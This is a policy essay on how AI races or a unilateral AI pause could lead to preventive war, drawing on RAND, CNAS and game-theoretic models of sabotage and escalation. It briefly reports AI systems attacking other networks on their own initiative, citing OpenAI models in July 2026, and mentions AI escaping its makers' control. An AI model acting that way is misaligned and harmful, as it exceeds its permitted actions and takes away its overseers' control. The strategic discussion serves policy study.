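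The closest historical precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until August 1949, and it is fairly reassuring. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own bombs, and some prominent Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking first. The government rejected the idea, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for advocating it in public. But American leaders had only a small stock of bombs at first, so they could not count on a quick victory, and they expected to remain strong after losing their monopoly. Leaders who expected an AI monopoly to be permanent might decide differently.

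### What leaders would have to believe about AI

For AI to cause a preventive war, a government's leaders would have to believe several things at once:

- The rival's AI will bring it a large and lasting military advantage.
- The rival will use this advantage against them, or lose control of the AI.
- They cannot catch up, copy the AI or protect themselves in time.
- An attack will delay the rival long enough to matter.
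- The likely costs of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war, are smaller than those of waiting.

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND use preventive-war theory to examine how leaders judge the threat from a rival's AI, how well they expect an attack to work and how bad they expect the consequences to be. The danger depends heavily on how much power leaders think the AI will have. A government has no reason to start a war over a technology it expects to be useful but ordinary, but it might accept enormous risks if it expects AI to decide who dominates the world.

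Many people close to the industry hold the second view. LawAI, a legal research institute, says many leaders expect militarily decisive effects from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. It cites Amodei's prediction that a country with advanced AGI could run a "country of geniuses" in every data centre, and asks what the Allies could have built in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers.

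Others doubt that superior AI would make a country dominant. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because American nuclear weapons still deter an attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that an AGI might identify the best gamble in a war, but it would still be a gamble. Mazarr notes that even brilliant designs can take years to test and manufacture. If they are right, a country that attacked a rival's AI programme would risk nuclear war to prevent a change it could have survived.

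Governments' beliefs about AGI can affect the risk of war even if they are wrong. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warns that governments may be more tempted to attack as they come to see AGI as a potentially permanent advantage. He says the idea of bombing data centres is already taking hold in capitals around the world, and calls such talk irresponsible. A proposal meant to deter a rival could therefore also convince its leaders that AI is worth going to war over.

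If the United States pauses AI development and China does not, the United States becomes the country losing ground. Its lead shrinks while its armed forces are still very strong, which is when a state is most tempted to attack. But unlike Germany in 1914, it could end its decline by restarting development, at far less risk than going to war.

Restarting its own AI development would help only a government that considers that AI reasonably safe. A government that paused because it believed any superintelligence could kill everyone would think a restart risked the same disaster. It would then have to choose between a possible war and what it regarded as near-certain extinction. Governments with this belief could therefore be the most willing to fight.

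### The "suicide region"

A country that fears losing can also rush to deploy its own AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two identical countries, each deciding when to deploy AGI. The model does not include attacks on the rival, but it helps explain why a shared danger may not make either country careful.

The winner's AI is worth V if it is safe, and the probability of that is π. Building and deploying it costs I. If the AI is unsafe, both countries lose D. The country that comes second receives a share S of the benefits. The payoffs are:

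- for the country that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other country: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because both countries suffer wherever the AI was built. It therefore cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better if V is above V_P* = I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is above V_S* = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two the suicide region:

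V_P* < V < V_S*

When the AI's value is between V_P* and V_S*, each country deploys even though it expects a net loss. Suppose that I is 10, the harm from a disaster (D) is 100, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe and the country that loses the race gets nothing. Then V_P* is 20 and V_S* is 120. If the AI is worth 60, a country that deploys first expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. It expects −50 if it lets its rival deploy, so it deploys first. If D were 1,000, V_S* would rise to 1,020 but V_P* would stay at 20, so a worse disaster widens the range in which countries rush.

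Tan also gives a condition for the region to exist, but it does not follow from these formulas. The formulas imply that the region exists whenever (1 − π)D is greater than IS/(1 − 2S). If the loser gets nothing, any shared loss is enough for it to exist.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything, both countries suffer equally from a disaster, and a country that waits can be sure its rival will deploy. In the example, if both waited, each would get zero, which is better than −30. In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two countries decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. According to Tan, mutual restraint can be stable in that model if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's analysis, the countries are already racing and each assumes its rival will continue. This suggests that a joint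 pause is easier to maintain if governments agree on it before either expects to win soon.

A country is more likely to rush if it is confident in its own safety work. In the example, if a country believes that its AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the value at which it prefers to go first falls from 20 to (10 − 100 × 0.1)/0.5 = 0. A country that had paused could reason this way as a country outside the pause approached the frontier, and abandon the pause on safety grounds.

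Adding sabotage to Tan's model shows how a race could lead to an attack. If sabotage were certain to stop the rival, and its expected loss were below 30, it would be better than both deploying first and waiting. Real sabotage is much less reliable, but leaders who saw a dangerous race and certain defeat as their only other options would still find it attractive.

### How limited sabotage could become a war

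A government that orders sabotage usually wants to avoid a war. It hopes to keep the operation secret, or at least deniable, so that the victim can ignore it without losing face. If the operation becomes public, as Stuxnet did, the victim's leaders may feel they have to respond.

The victims of an attack may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers and officials suspected Baghdad. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted code that pointed to North Korea.

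An attack on a Chinese AI developer could come from several sources. Delaney notes that the reasons for sabotage apply to any pair of rivals, and Russia might want to slow both leading powers. If the United States had paused and demanded that China do the same, China would probably suspect the United States first. AI systems can also attack on their own, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A government that found a foreign model in its laboratories' networks would struggle to tell whether someone had ordered the attack or it was an accident.

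Even a correctly aimed operation can harm bystanders. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware, NotPetya, spread around the world, paralysed the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. Malware written to corrupt AI training could spread too, because data centres in many countries use the same Nvidia software.

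A physical attack has a similar problem because data centres serve many kinds of customers. The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's sites in March 2026 interrupted banks and payment companies. A Chinese data centre that trains AI models might also hold hospital records or run military logistics. The attacker might not know this, and the Chinese government might conclude that the hospital or the army had been the real target.

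The victim may then retaliate in kind. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes the strikes on Amazon as Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later published a list of targets that included dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The United States has the world's largest stock of AI chips, so it has the most to lose if countries start destroying each other's data centres. If it had paused AI development, such attacks would also remove some of its ability to restart.

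Repeated attacks add to the risk of war. Holding China's AI programme at the same level for ten years might take 20 successful attacks, each delaying it by six months. If each cyberattack has a 2% chance of starting a major war, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If only one attack in three works, the attacker needs about 60 attempts, and the chance rises to 70%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. The risk per attempt could rise if China lost patience, or fall if both governments came to treat such attacks as routine.

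An attack on an AI programme would be most dangerous if it made a nuclear power fear for its nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment showed in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that the same satellites, radars and communication networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack meant to weaken conventional forces could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. An attack on data centres could cause the same confusion if the Chinese armed forces used them for early warning or communications.

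Spying can lead to war even if it damages nothing. Hackers might break into a military network only to find out how advanced its AI is, but they usually gain access that they could later use to disable the network, and the defenders can't tell whether they plan to. Progress in AI could also frighten a nuclear power if it seemed likely to help a rival find its missile submarines and mobile launchers. Leaders who thought they were about to lose their ability to retaliate might disperse their missiles or let junior commanders launch them, and the other side could see those steps as preparation for an attack.

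### What the evidence on cyberattacks suggests

States have rarely answered cyberattacks with military force. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness reported in 2014 that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had used cyberattacks against each other from 2001 to 2011, mostly with limited effects. A 2019 study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Perry World House notes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

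American agencies have said since 2023 that Chinese hackers have hidden inside the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict. The United States has responded with public accusations, sanctions and better defences. Israel did bomb a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire and Hamas could not threaten Israel with comparable force.

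War games and a survey also point to restraint. Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed war games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016. The players, many of them officers and officials, hesitated to launch cyberattacks because they feared escalation, yet seldom reacted strongly when the other side launched them. In a survey by Sarah Kreps and Schneider (2019), Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack that did the same damage.

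War games that involve nuclear weapons are less reassuring. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams received a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and most of them used it. Teams that learned their own system was vulnerable often gave commanders advance authority to launch or automated part of the launch process. Most of these teams did not respond with a nuclear attack, but their precautions would make an accidental one more likely.

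In 2020, Jason Healey and Robert Jervis suggested a way to reconcile these findings. In calm periods, cyberattacks can ease tensions because they let leaders respond to an insult without killing anyone. In a serious crisis, the same attacks can make war more likely because each side may fear that the other is about to disable its forces.

An attempt to enforce a pause could begin with a single covert operation against a Chinese laboratory, which would resemble earlier cases, most of which ended without war. It could then grow into a series of operations against a programme that Beijing considered vital, backed by a public threat of air strikes. That would have little in common with the earlier cases. Governments have also tended to choose cyberattacks that they expected the victim to tolerate, so past restraint may be weak evidence of how a country would respond to an operation that crippled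 its AI industry.

### The Stokes report on stopping Chinese AGI

In late August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) drew unusual attention to the idea of striking Chinese data centres. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme and worked in the White House under President Barack Obama. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers what Washington and Beijing might do at different stages, from a race in which neither has it to a world in which both do.

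Stokes discusses using force if China reaches AGI first or is about to, perhaps through a "surprise technological breakthrough". He proposes that the government study diplomatic measures, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China finished developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. He also warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

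Stokes formally recommends holding an exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene", which is milder than the headlines suggest. He wants agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify action, which sites they would attack, which weapons they would use, and how likely the attack would be to cause a general war. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI and holding diplomatic talks that include AGI.

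Critics mostly objected to treating a strike as an option at all. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be reckless to hit data centres over what they might do in the future. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China could use the same reasoning to justify bombing American data centres.

The Global Times article *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the report a sign that technology containment had turned into "fantasies of force". It pointed to the think tank's ties to government and warned that such ideas could become official policy. It argued that any country's power grids or chip factories could become targets if a rival labelled them a strategic threat. The article expresses the official line, but Chinese military planners would have good reason to take the possibility of such strikes seriously.

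An exercise could still be useful, because it might persuade American officials before a crisis that no available strike would work. It could also do harm if Beijing learned of it and concluded that Washington was preparing an attack. Beijing would be less likely to conclude this if the exercise also tested offers, joint inspections and a restart of American AI development.

Stokes considers how to keep China from winning a race, but a pause would make the situation he describes much more likely. If the United States stopped and China did not, China would probably reach the level at which the United States had stopped within about a year, even without a surprise breakthrough. American leaders could roughly foresee the date by which they would have to decide whether to use force, which would give them time to prepare but also put them under growing pressure to act. Stealing China's technology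 would help the United States in a race, but it would not stop a dangerous Chinese project.

### Measures to keep a conflict limited

Supporters of deterrence want governments to announce which projects they would attack, so that nobody crosses a line by accident. Mazarr doubts that anyone could define such a line for superintelligence, and fears that both sides would watch each other with growing paranoia until they reached a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even a clear line, such as a limit on the size of data centres, puts the government that draws it under pressure to enforce it. Obama warned Syria in 2012 not to use chemical weapons. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, he prepared to strike but then accepted a Russian plan to remove the weapons. His critics said this damaged American credibility, and fear of such criticism could push a later president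 into an attack that no longer made sense.

Crisis channels let leaders explain an accident or deny responsibility for an attack, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident line would also need technical staff who could quickly establish what had happened. A government that practises covert sabotage weakens its own channel, because the other side has little reason to believe it when it truthfully denies an attack.

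*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, which would reduce the pressure for revenge but also make it easier for leaders to decide to attack. A country outside the pause that feared an attack would have an incentive to build near homes instead, or to put its AI inside existing military bases.

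Mazarr calls his own approach Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, it asks the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing. The United States would therefore also keep the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The two governments could also work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

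Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War for their "Rideout" strategy. Each superpower became less afraid of a surprise attack once it knew its forces could survive one. They blame much of the present danger on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If the United States could protect its AI industry and counter a rival's new weapons, being second would be less frightening, and hasty deployment and preventive attack would be less tempting.

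Both RAND strategies address the fear behind preventive war by making rapid AI progress less threatening to other countries, without stopping it. They do not solve the problem of a system that escapes its makers' control, because promises and retaliation do not deter an AI. Mazarr expects a series of serious but separate incidents, for which a resilient society would be well prepared. A government that had paused because it feared extinction would not find this enough. It could still adopt parts of the approach, such as better intelligence and protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, without promising never to act.

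Sharing the benefits of AI would deal with the commitment problem more directly. In Tan's model, a country has less reason to rush if it receives a larger share when it comes second. With the numbers used above, the loser would need to receive about 45% of the benefits for countries to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the winner's gains. But a country that had just gained a decisive advantage could ignore the treaty. The arrangement would be believable only if it gave the other side something before the race ended, such as joint control of the largest data centres.

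Inspections could calm both sides as long as they showed that neither was close to AGI. Tan warns that they could have the opposite effect if a country learned that its rival was about to build AGI, because it might then rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. This is a reason to inspect chips and training runs during a pause, while everyone is still far from AGI, and to agree in advance what happens if inspectors find a violation.

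### Wars over smaller outsiders

An attack on a middle-sized state would carry much less risk of nuclear war, but it could still lead to a long and deadly conventional war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The invasion took weeks, but the occupation and the violence that followed lasted years and killed well over 100,000 people. An AI project would be at least as hard to assess from outside as Iraq's weapons programmes were, and an attacker that wanted to be sure the work had stopped might also end up occupying the country.

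Such an attack could also cause a dispute between the two powers. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country friendly to China, China might suspect the Americans of using the pause to destroy a Chinese partner's economy. If American troops seized chips, China would want to know where they went. Such suspicions would be easier to answer if the two powers carried out the operation together, or at least shared intelligence and agreed on how to destroy captured chips.

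A data centre at risk of attack in a small host country might belong to a foreign company, like the Amazon sites that Iran hit. If an American company broke the pause at a data centre abroad and China attacked the site, the US government might treat this as an attack on the United States, even if it disapproved of what the company was doing. The company's home government should therefore act first.

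If the United States stayed outside the pause, China would be the country with a motive for a preventive attack. Its stronger rival would be moving further ahead, and China would have no programme of its own that could quickly close the gap. It could attack American data centres with cyber weapons, but open strikes on American soil would almost certainly start a war that it had little hope of winning. It might instead use force closer to home, or expand its nuclear arsenal so that the United States could never be confident of disarming it. A larger arsenal would not stop American AI, but it would protect China against the domination its leaders feared, at a lower risk than an attack.
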